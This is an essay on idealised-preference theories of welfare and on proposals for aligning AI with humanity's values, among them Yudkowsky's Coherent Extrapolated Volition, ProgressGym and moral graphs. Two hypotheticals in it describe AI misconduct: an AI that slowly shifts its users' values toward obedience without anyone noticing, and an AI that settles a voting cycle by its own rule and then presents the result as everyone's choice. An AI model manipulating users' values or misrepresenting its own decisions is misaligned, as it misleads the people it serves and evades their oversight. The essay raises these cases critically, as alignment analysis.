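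Alternatively, we could let people choose how to be idealised. Coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for extrapolating humanity's values, does something similar by appealing to the people we wish we were. But people may also be torn about how to be idealised, and some would choose badly. For example, a member of a sect might want her ideal self never to hear criticism of the sect.

If we say that she would choose differently if she were better informed, we need an idealised version of her to choose the procedure, and a procedure to produce that version. Carlsmith compares this to telling people who disagree about voting systems to vote on them using the best system. It is also not enough that the idealised person approves of the process that produced her, since a thoroughly brainwashed person may approve of the brainwashing.

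Carlsmith has similar trouble deciding when idealisation should stop. If what is good for him is whatever ten copies of him would conclude after a thousand years of thought, he wonders why it shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years. He says that choosing feels like a game of naming the largest number.

One response is to hope that all the plausible procedures produce the same values. Another is to accept some vagueness. Carlsmith points out that probably few of his possible idealised selves would want to eat as many bricks as they could, so devoting his life to it would be a mistake. We can turn this into a partial ordering by saying that one option is better for a person than another if every plausible idealisation of her prefers it. Suppose Clara also has an offer from a charity that spends its donations on its director's house. Both versions of Clara would put this offer last,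 so it is the worst of her three options, while going abroad and staying at home remain unranked relative to each other. We still have to decide which idealisations are plausible, but we don't have to choose just one.

Carlsmith concludes that people can't always find out what to value by asking what they would value in ideal conditions. He thinks they partly have to create their values by choosing, and can treat their idealised selves as advisers they are free to ignore. This seems right about Clara, but it is wrong about Lonnie, because milk would make him ill whatever he chose.

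### Correcting one mistake at a time

Cases like Lonnie's suggest a weaker theory: if a person values something because of a false belief, and would value it less or not at all if she learned the truth, she has a reason to revise that value. The theory doesn't specify where she would end up if she revised everything. It needs only the part of Railton's argument that he thought fairly secure, namely that we often know how a desire would change if one belief changed.

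Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments don't apply to theories that require limited information. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* also distinguishes theories based on informed preferences from those based on ideal preferences, and defends the former.

The weaker theory gives clear answers in several cases. Lonnie should not drink the milk, and the woman in Sobel's example should not marry her sweetheart. In one of Carlsmith's cases, Alfred wants to make his puppy happy, but the puppy is a robot that feels nothing, so he has no reason to take it to the park for its sake. A slaveholder who keeps slaves only because he thinks they are content has to reconsider when he learns they are not.

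The theory only partly resolves the case of Giovanni, another of Carlsmith's characters. He thinks that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is all right to buy a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the two. He can't consistently hold all three views, but the theory doesn't determine which he should give up. Harriet wants a colleague to fail and wishes she didn't. Her desire doesn't depend on a false belief, so the theory doesn't resolve her conflict. It also leaves open what Clara should choose and whether the altruist should read the novel.

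In his 2009 paper, Sobel also mentions someone who has never tasted pineapple but would love it. This person has no false belief for the theory to correct. We could extend the theory to cover missing information that bears on a particular choice, and this would cause no problem in the pineapple case. But Clara's case also involved missing information, so the extended theory may give different answers depending on what a person learns first.

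Correcting a false belief can also lead a person to choose worse than before. Suppose a man believes that his train leaves at nine, when it really leaves at ten. His watch is an hour slow, so he gets to the station at ten, just in time. If he corrects only his belief about the timetable, he will arrive at eleven and miss the train.

A defender of full idealisation could rightly say that only someone with no mistakes left is safe from this, but the man needs only to check his watch. He is like the reformer on a local peak, who could know that it was worth going further without knowing which arrangement was best.

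### The case for full idealisation

The defender could also ask why correcting one mistake should improve a person's judgement unless correcting all of them would make it perfect. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, thinks full-information theories appeal to us because of the intuitions that a person's good must be able to motivate her and that information puts her in a better position to judge it. He denies that any single theory can satisfy both. The second intuition supports the defender if information affects only accuracy. But learning everything would also change what a person could enjoy, imagine and wonder about, as with the scientist. We can therefore be confident that Lonnie is a better judge of drinks once he knows he is dehydrated, but less confident that full information would make him a better judge of everything.

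Full idealisation does better than the weaker theory with people whose whole outlook has adapted to a bad situation. A woman brought up to expect very little may be content without believing anything false about her own life. Her A+ would know first-hand what it is like to have an education and a choice of work. On the weaker theory, we can't criticise her contentment unless we find a false belief behind it, such as the belief that women who study become ill. This is an advantage for the defender of full idealisation, but it doesn't require a single final state. If she would want more after any reasonable way of learning about other lives, she is missing something, even if different ways of learning would lead her to different careers.

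Railton gives the defender no assurance that full information would also change the planter who knows what slavery does to his slaves and doesn't care. Smith's convergence would have ensured this change if every rational person cared about such things. Railton accepts that some people may have objective interests in things the rest of us find wrong or repulsive, and he thinks we should object to these things as immoral rather than insist that they can't be good for anyone. On his account, then, the planter may be right about his own good, and an abolitionist has to criticise him for what he does to the slaves.

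## Extrapolating the values of humanity

A theory of one person's good can't resolve the conflict between a planter and his slaves, because he might still want their labour after any amount of reflection, and they would still want their freedom. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, faced this problem for the whole of humanity. He expected that someone would eventually build an AI far more capable than any human, and that its goal would largely determine everyone's future. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) argued that the programmers should not choose this goal themselves. Instead, the AI should work out humanity's extrapolated values, meaning what people would come to value if they learned more, reflected further and developed morally, and act where those values agree.

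### What people would want

Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond. The diamond is in box B, but Fred thinks it is in box A and asks for box A. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

To find the volition of humanity, the AI would ask what people would want under four conditions:

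1. They know more, as Fred would if he looked inside the boxes.
2. They think faster and better, so they notice solutions that would otherwise have taken them another week to find.
3. They are closer to the people they wish they were.
4. They have grown up further together, since people develop their values by living with others and not "alone in a padded cell".

The third condition matters when people have desires they disapprove of. Suppose Fred plans to kill Steve. He tells himself that he is protecting others, but he really just hates Steve. He believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, the plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition, even though Fred has decided to do it.

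Extrapolation becomes less reliable the further it goes. Yudkowsky uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now, "spread" for how unpredictable the result is, and "muddle" for how much the person's wishes contradict one another. There is almost no distance between Fred and a Fred who has looked in the boxes. But suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and we ask him what kind of AI he would build. He would need years of education before he could answer, and Yudkowsky thinks different possible Freds would probably give different answers.

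*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wonders whether a pattern in a mathematical game will die out. If education turned the hunter-gatherer into the computer scientist, it would be odd to say that he had wanted to know about the pattern all along. Yet some of his present wishes already apply to AI, and it can be much easier to predict what someone would reject than what he would choose. Yudkowsky points out that the hunter-gatherer would not want a machine to cover the solar system with paperclips, even if he doesn't know what a paperclip is.

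### When wishes conflict

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to consider how strongly people want something and how settled their reasons are, as well as how many people want it. A weak and confused preference of 60 per cent of humanity might therefore not prevail against a strong and clear preference of 10 per cent. He gave no formula for this. If each person in the majority counted for 1 and each person in the minority for 6, the two sides would balance, and a slightly different weighting would decide the result.

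He expected reflection to remove many conflicts. Some people disagree only because they have the facts wrong, and others because of impulses they would rather not have. He also thought that hatreds tend to cancel out. Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis want opposite things, but people who love everyone, as Gandhi did, want compatible things. These are good reasons to expect more agreement after reflection than there is now. But well-informed people of good will can still disagree. Sen's three children, for example, might love one another and yet each have a serious claim to the flute.

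Where extrapolated wishes diverge, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to leave options open and wait for people to decide. He also thought the AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could understand. He thought this a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

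While writing the essay, Yudkowsky changed his mind about how firmly to build in such rules. He came to think that the AI's first task was to find out what kind of system humanity would want, and he worried that demanding wide agreement would make it too hard to replace the programmers' first attempt. But he still insisted that the AI must not force an answer. If it discovered that humanity doesn't want anything coherent, it should fail visibly and safely.

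Yudkowsky's proposal depends less on a final state than it may seem to, because the AI would extrapolate only far enough to find agreement. He hoped for "emergency first aid" rather than a plan for the whole future, and he thought it quite unlikely that there was one grand moral theory for everyone to discover.

The programmers still have to choose a way of extrapolating, and Carlsmith doubts that any choice is neutral. Yudkowsky answers that they need only a satisfactory first version, which humanity's extrapolated wishes could then replace. He admits that different first versions might lead to different final ones, each the best by its own standard, and says he would accept any of them if the world was a nice place to live. This is sensible, but it means extrapolation may not find a single set of values that belongs to humanity. It also requires a separate judgement about which worlds are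 nice.

### Three groups and four futures

People may agree that they should leave their present state but disagree about where to go. Suppose a society is in state W and could move to X, Y or Z. Its three equally sized groups rank the four states differently, even after long reflection.

| Group | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | X | Y | Z | W |
| B | Y | Z | X | W |
| C | Z | X | Y | W |

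Suppose three groups, A, B and C, compare three states, X, Y and Z. A and C prefer X to Y, A and B prefer Y to Z, and B and C prefer Z to X. Each state loses to one of the others by two to one, so the majority's preferences form a circle. Condorcet described circles like this in 1785. More reflection won't necessarily break the circle, because no group has contradicted itself.

If the society votes on two states at a time, the state that enters last always wins, so the order of the votes determines the outcome. If the society first chooses between X and Y, X wins and then loses to Z. If it starts with Y and Z, X wins in the end, and if it starts with Z and X, Y does. An AI instructed to bring about the future that humanity likes best would have to break this cycle by some rule of its own, and it could then present the result as everybody's choice.

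But all three groups rank W last, so X, Y and Z are each better than W, though unranked against one another. This partial ordering is enough to show that the society should not stay at W just because nobody can say which future is best. Even drawing lots between X, Y and Z would be better for every group than staying, because each group ranks all three above W.

Suppose W is a slave society, and the groups disagree about what should happen to the plantations. One wants to divide them into small farms for the freed people, another wants the workers to run them together, and another wants the owners to keep them and pay wages. The groups could abolish slavery first and decide what to do with the land later. They would still have to check that abolition was an improvement in itself, since freed people with neither land nor wages might starve, but they can do this by comparing it with W, without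 ranking the three futures.

The agreement depends on who takes part. If the planters form a fourth group and rank W first, leaving W no longer has everyone's support, although a majority still favours it. If strength of feeling counts and the planters care enough, they might even prevail. To rule this out, we need the moral premise that nobody's wish to own other people should count, which the rankings don't include.

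### Progress and drift

The groups agree about W after reflecting on it, but a society's values can also change without anyone reflecting. In *Whither Moral Progress?*, Yudkowsky (2008) asked how we could tell moral progress from a random walk, a series of steps in no particular direction. If we measure progress by how similar each earlier period is to our own, random changes will look like progress too.

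Suppose a society answers 100 moral questions with yes or no, and in each century every answer has a 10 per cent chance of changing for no reason. A historian then compares past answers with today's.

| Centuries ago | Answers that agree with today's, on average |
|---|---|
| 8 | 58 |
| 5 | 66 |
| 3 | 76 |
| 2 | 82 |
| 1 | 90 |
| 0 | 100 |

She sees eight centuries of steady improvement, although nothing has improved. Someone who lived eight centuries ago and could see the future would see steady decline, because agreement with her own answers would fall from 100 to 58 over the same period.

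Yudkowsky considers the reply that we don't think of ourselves as the peak of morality. He is unsure about the moral status of chimpanzees, for example, and can easily imagine a future civilisation regarding them as people and condemning us for how we treated them. But he doesn't think this proves that past changes were progress, because we could mistake them for progress and expect more of the same.

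Defining progress as an increase in some good thing doesn't solve the problem either. If progress just meant that people help one another more, the most moral world would be one where they did nothing else. Yudkowsky quotes the computer scientist John McCarthy, who said life would then be like "a procession of ants following each other around in a circle". McCarthy's joke is a good objection to making helpfulness the final end. But more help could still improve a selfish society, just as a shorter prison sentence can be an improvement when the current one is too harsh.

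One reader of the post suggested looking for reversals. In the example above, about 19 of the 100 answers would change and then change back at least once during the eight centuries. We would expect fewer reversals if values were moving in a consistent direction. Finding fewer could be good evidence against drift, but not of improvement, since the society that came to value order more and more also moved in a consistent direction.

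To tell progress from drift, we have to look at the reasons for each change. If people gave up slavery because they learned what slaves felt, a transition argument can show that they corrected an error, even if most other changes that century were drift. No such argument favours a random change over its reverse.

Yudkowsky also wanted to know how people acquire an ideal they previously lacked, such as democracy. The women who named sexual harassment after comparing their experiences show one way this can happen.

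### Learning from nine centuries of text

Researchers at Peking University and Cornell later tried to make AI systems learn from the history of values. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) warned that language models, AI systems that learn to write from huge amounts of text, also pick up the moral errors of the present and may then reinforce them in their users. They called this danger "value lock-in" and proposed that AI should learn how moral progress happens instead of copying the values of one period.

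The researchers collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022. For each of the nine centuries from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, they trained two versions of Meta's Llama 3, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion, making 18 historical models. Each was meant to represent the people of its century. The researchers asked the models moral questions and turned each model's answers into 19 numbers, which measured, for example, how much weight it gave to loyalty or to not deceiving people. They could then calculate how similar any two models' values were.

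They used the historical models to set three tests. In the first, an AI has to keep up with people's values as they change from century to century. In the second, it has to predict the values of later centuries. In the third, the AI also influences the simulated people, and the researchers check whether its influence moves them towards the values of later centuries or holds them back.

The researchers call the score in the last two tests a "measure of progress". In the test of anticipating later values, they take, for each century, the AI's highest similarity to the values of that century or any later one, and add up the results. In the last test, they do the same with the simulated people's similarity instead of the AI's. Suppose the first of these tests covers three centuries. An AI that exactly matches the values of the last century, with a similarity of 1, and has a similarity of 0.5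 to the other two scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Another AI that exactly matches the first century and has a similarity of 0.5 to the later two scores 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. If the same three centuries had come in the opposite order, the first AI would score 2 and the second would score 3.

ProgressGym measures changes in values, whether for better or worse. An AI scores higher for anticipating later values or for moving the simulated people toward them. English involvement in the slave trade grew enormously between 1600 and 1750, and if acceptance of slavery grew with it, an AI of 1600 could have earned points by anticipating this. Qiu and colleagues say they deliberately avoided assuming any direction for moral progress. That is a reasonable precaution against building in their own prejudices, but without a comparative standard or some other reason to think later values are better, the score can't measure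 progress.

Their results also leave it unclear whether the changes followed a predictable trend. If values drifted without one, extrapolating past changes would be no better than tracking current values. The researchers tried both approaches with two standard methods of training a model on people's choices between answers. With one method, tracking current values got the best score on the test of anticipating later values, 31.7 out of 45. With the other, extrapolation did better, scoring 29.5 at best, compared with 23.3 for tracking. Qiu and colleagues describe these results as exploratory and far from conclusive.

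Almost all the text was in English, and the historical models reflected past values only to a limited extent. The researchers later trained a second set to try to do better. They also recognised a more basic difficulty, that moral progress often seems to need new concepts. An AI that had extrapolated trends from the books of 1960 could have predicted growing support for women's equality, but it would have found no trend in the use of "sexual harassment", because the term did not exist yet. They suggest using AI for moral philosophy as well as for extrapolation.

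### Asking people which values are wiser

Another approach is to ask living people which changes in values they would consider an improvement. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, did this to produce a guide for training language models. The process has several steps:

1. A participant considers a question that someone might ask a chatbot. For example, a Christian girl is considering an abortion and wants to know what to do.
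2. A language model interviews the participant about what matters in answering it. If she offers a slogan, the model asks about important choices she has made herself and what she paid attention to.
3. The model writes a "values card", which has a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to.
4. Participants compare pairs of cards and judge which value is wiser in that context.
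5. The researchers combine these judgements into a "moral graph", a network that records which values people consider wiser than which others, and in what contexts.

The interview is supposed to get people past political slogans. A participant who starts with "pro-choice" may end up asking whether the chatbot can help the girl make her own decision without pushing an agenda. Someone who wants her to obey a religious leader may end up asking whether it can help her find people with more experience of life, which a chatbot could do while still helping her make her own decision.

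Klingefjord and colleagues call one value "wiser" than another for a person in some context if, once she has learned to choose by it, she no longer needs the other. The new value may clarify what was important about the old one, or balance it against something else. For example, a doctor who used to value telling patients everything might come to value telling them what they want to know, when they are ready to hear it. She no longer needs the old value because she has kept what was good about it. Klingefjord and colleagues take this idea partly from Charles Taylor, and say it lets them describe moral learning without any ultimate justification or universal rule.

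They tried the process with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three questions chosen to be divisive. Of the participants, 89.1 per cent felt it represented them well, and 89 per cent thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value wasn't voted the wisest. On abortion, values from women who had sought advice about it often ranked near the top, although nobody had designated these women as experts.

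That last result is the most encouraging, because it suggests that participants could recognise relevant experience. The high approval shows that people with opposing politics can accept the same process, but not that they ranked the values correctly. Most white Virginians in 1750 might have been just as satisfied with a graph that ranked a master's kindness to his slaves as the wisest value. Averaging everyone's values would be no better, and Klingefjord and colleagues rightly object that it would discard what some people have learned.

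Votes on pairs of values can also go in a circle, as the three groups' votes did. No value in the circle would then be the wisest, though people might still agree that every value in it was wiser than some value outside it.

### Living with disagreement

Others think it is a mistake to look for agreement on values at all. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that rational people who talked for long enough under ideal conditions would all accept a single ethics. They compare it with Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but equally consistent geometry. They think people can likewise work on AI safety without assuming convergence. Most of these researchers work at Google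 DeepMind, though they speak only for themselves.

Leibo and colleagues treat coherent extrapolated volition as an example of the thinking they reject. This is only partly fair, since Yudkowsky allowed that humanity's wishes might not converge. They acknowledge that careful versions of the proposal allow for a great deal of uncertainty, but object that these versions still give a hypothetical, idealised humanity authority over the actual one. Yudkowsky denied that the AI's conclusions would have any moral authority, and said he would not be obliged to change his own opinions to match them. But a very powerful AI would act on its conclusions, so his denial might not reassure people who disagreed with them.

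Leibo and colleagues want to ask "How can we live together?" instead of how to align AI with human values. They take their title from Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a large quilt out of many different pieces. Courts, parliaments and habits of compromise hold a society together even when its members disagree about religion or fairness. They argue that an AI should therefore learn what is appropriate in each setting, such as when bluntness counts as honesty and when it counts as rudeness. Communities should be able to keep adapting it to their own norms, and several overlapping authorities should govern it instead of one.

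The researchers cite evidence that some disagreements persist despite more education, information and time to think. This evidence is a good reason not to design an AI that works only if everyone ends up agreeing. It doesn't show whether people would agree under ideal conditions, because nobody has lived in them, but the builders of an actual system don't need to know that.

Living together peacefully may not be enough. Leibo and colleagues include coercion among the things that can keep a society stable, and American slavery was stable for a long time. An AI that learned the norms of a plantation in 1800 would have treated helping the owner catch a runaway as appropriate. Leibo and colleagues deny that "anything goes" and point out that people widely condemn extreme acts such as war crimes. But Leibo and colleagues regard these condemnations as practical principles with a history rather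 than timeless truths. To support abolition, they also need to say who "we" are in "How can we live together?", because the slaves lived on the plantation too and the arrangement harmed them.

Even if we reject the axiom, people can still agree on particular comparisons. The three groups never converge on a best future, but they all want to leave W. If people with very different religions and ideas of fairness condemn torture, each for their own reasons, that agreement can guide an AI even though their other values never converge.

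### Whether a process can notice its own corruption

Perhaps the most serious objection to all these proposals is that, without a final standard, no one can tell when the process has gone wrong. Suppose millions of people ask an AI for advice, and each year they vote on whether they like its values. At first they give obedience a weight of 50 out of 100. The AI's advice is slightly too deferential to authority, which raises that weight by 2 points a year. The voters approve every time, because their values have changed along with the AI's. After twenty years they give obedience a weight of 90, and no vote has revealed a problem.

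A final standard helps to catch this only if the standard is correct. Its defender can say that if the right weight is 50, then 52 is already a mistake. But comparing values with a fixed standard doesn't reveal errors in the standard itself. Suppose that the programmers had lived in 1800 and fixed the proper weight of a wife's obedience to her husband at 80. Their AI would have treated every later improvement in the position of women as corruption and tried to reverse it.

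Yudkowsky thought this was a decisive reason against giving an AI a list of moral principles. Even if ten principles each have an independent 90 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 35 per cent. Buchanan and Powell reject fixed lists of norms as a measure of progress for much the same reason. A mistaken list is much more dangerous in a powerful AI than in a book, because later generations can ignore a book.

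Yudkowsky also imagines that programmers from al-Qaeda are building the AI, and asks what advice we would give them. They wouldn't listen if we told them to adopt our values. The most useful advice they might accept is to allow for their own errors and include everyone in the extrapolation, and Yudkowsky thinks we should take this advice ourselves.

But this doesn't explain how to detect the growing weight on obedience. One way is to compare the AI's users with people who don't use it. If non-users still give obedience a weight of 50, the AI is probably causing the change. Users may have changed their values because the AI taught them something, so we also need to check whether its advice was accurate, and whether they still approve of their new values after hearing from critics and learning how the AI influenced them. These checks rely on standards such as honesty, but they don't require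 a complete account of the right values.

Comparison and criticism would fail to reveal mistakes if everyone used the same AI, since there would be nobody to compare with and the critics would have the same bias. This is a reason to keep several independent systems and communities, as Leibo and colleagues recommend for different reasons. Neither this variety nor a fixed standard can guarantee that someone will notice every mistake.

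Yudkowsky considered adding a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the result of the extrapolation and could only approve it or turn the AI off. He saw that such a judge would have the prejudices of his own time. An American abolitionist of 1800 who saw the United States of 2000 might be glad that slavery had ended, but reject the whole future because marriages between black and white people shocked him. Without a judge, though, nothing would stop a selfish majority. Yudkowsky accepted that if 80 per cent of people remained selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20 per cent.

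He still refused to write a bill of rights into the AI from the start. He thought doing so would amount to taking over the world, and that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. This caution makes sense for a long list, and for rights whose limits people still dispute. But we can be much surer that nobody should own another person than that any method of extrapolation works. If a method recommended bringing back slavery, we would have good reason to think it had failed. A programmer who doubts she could get ten rights correct could still include only a ban on slavery.
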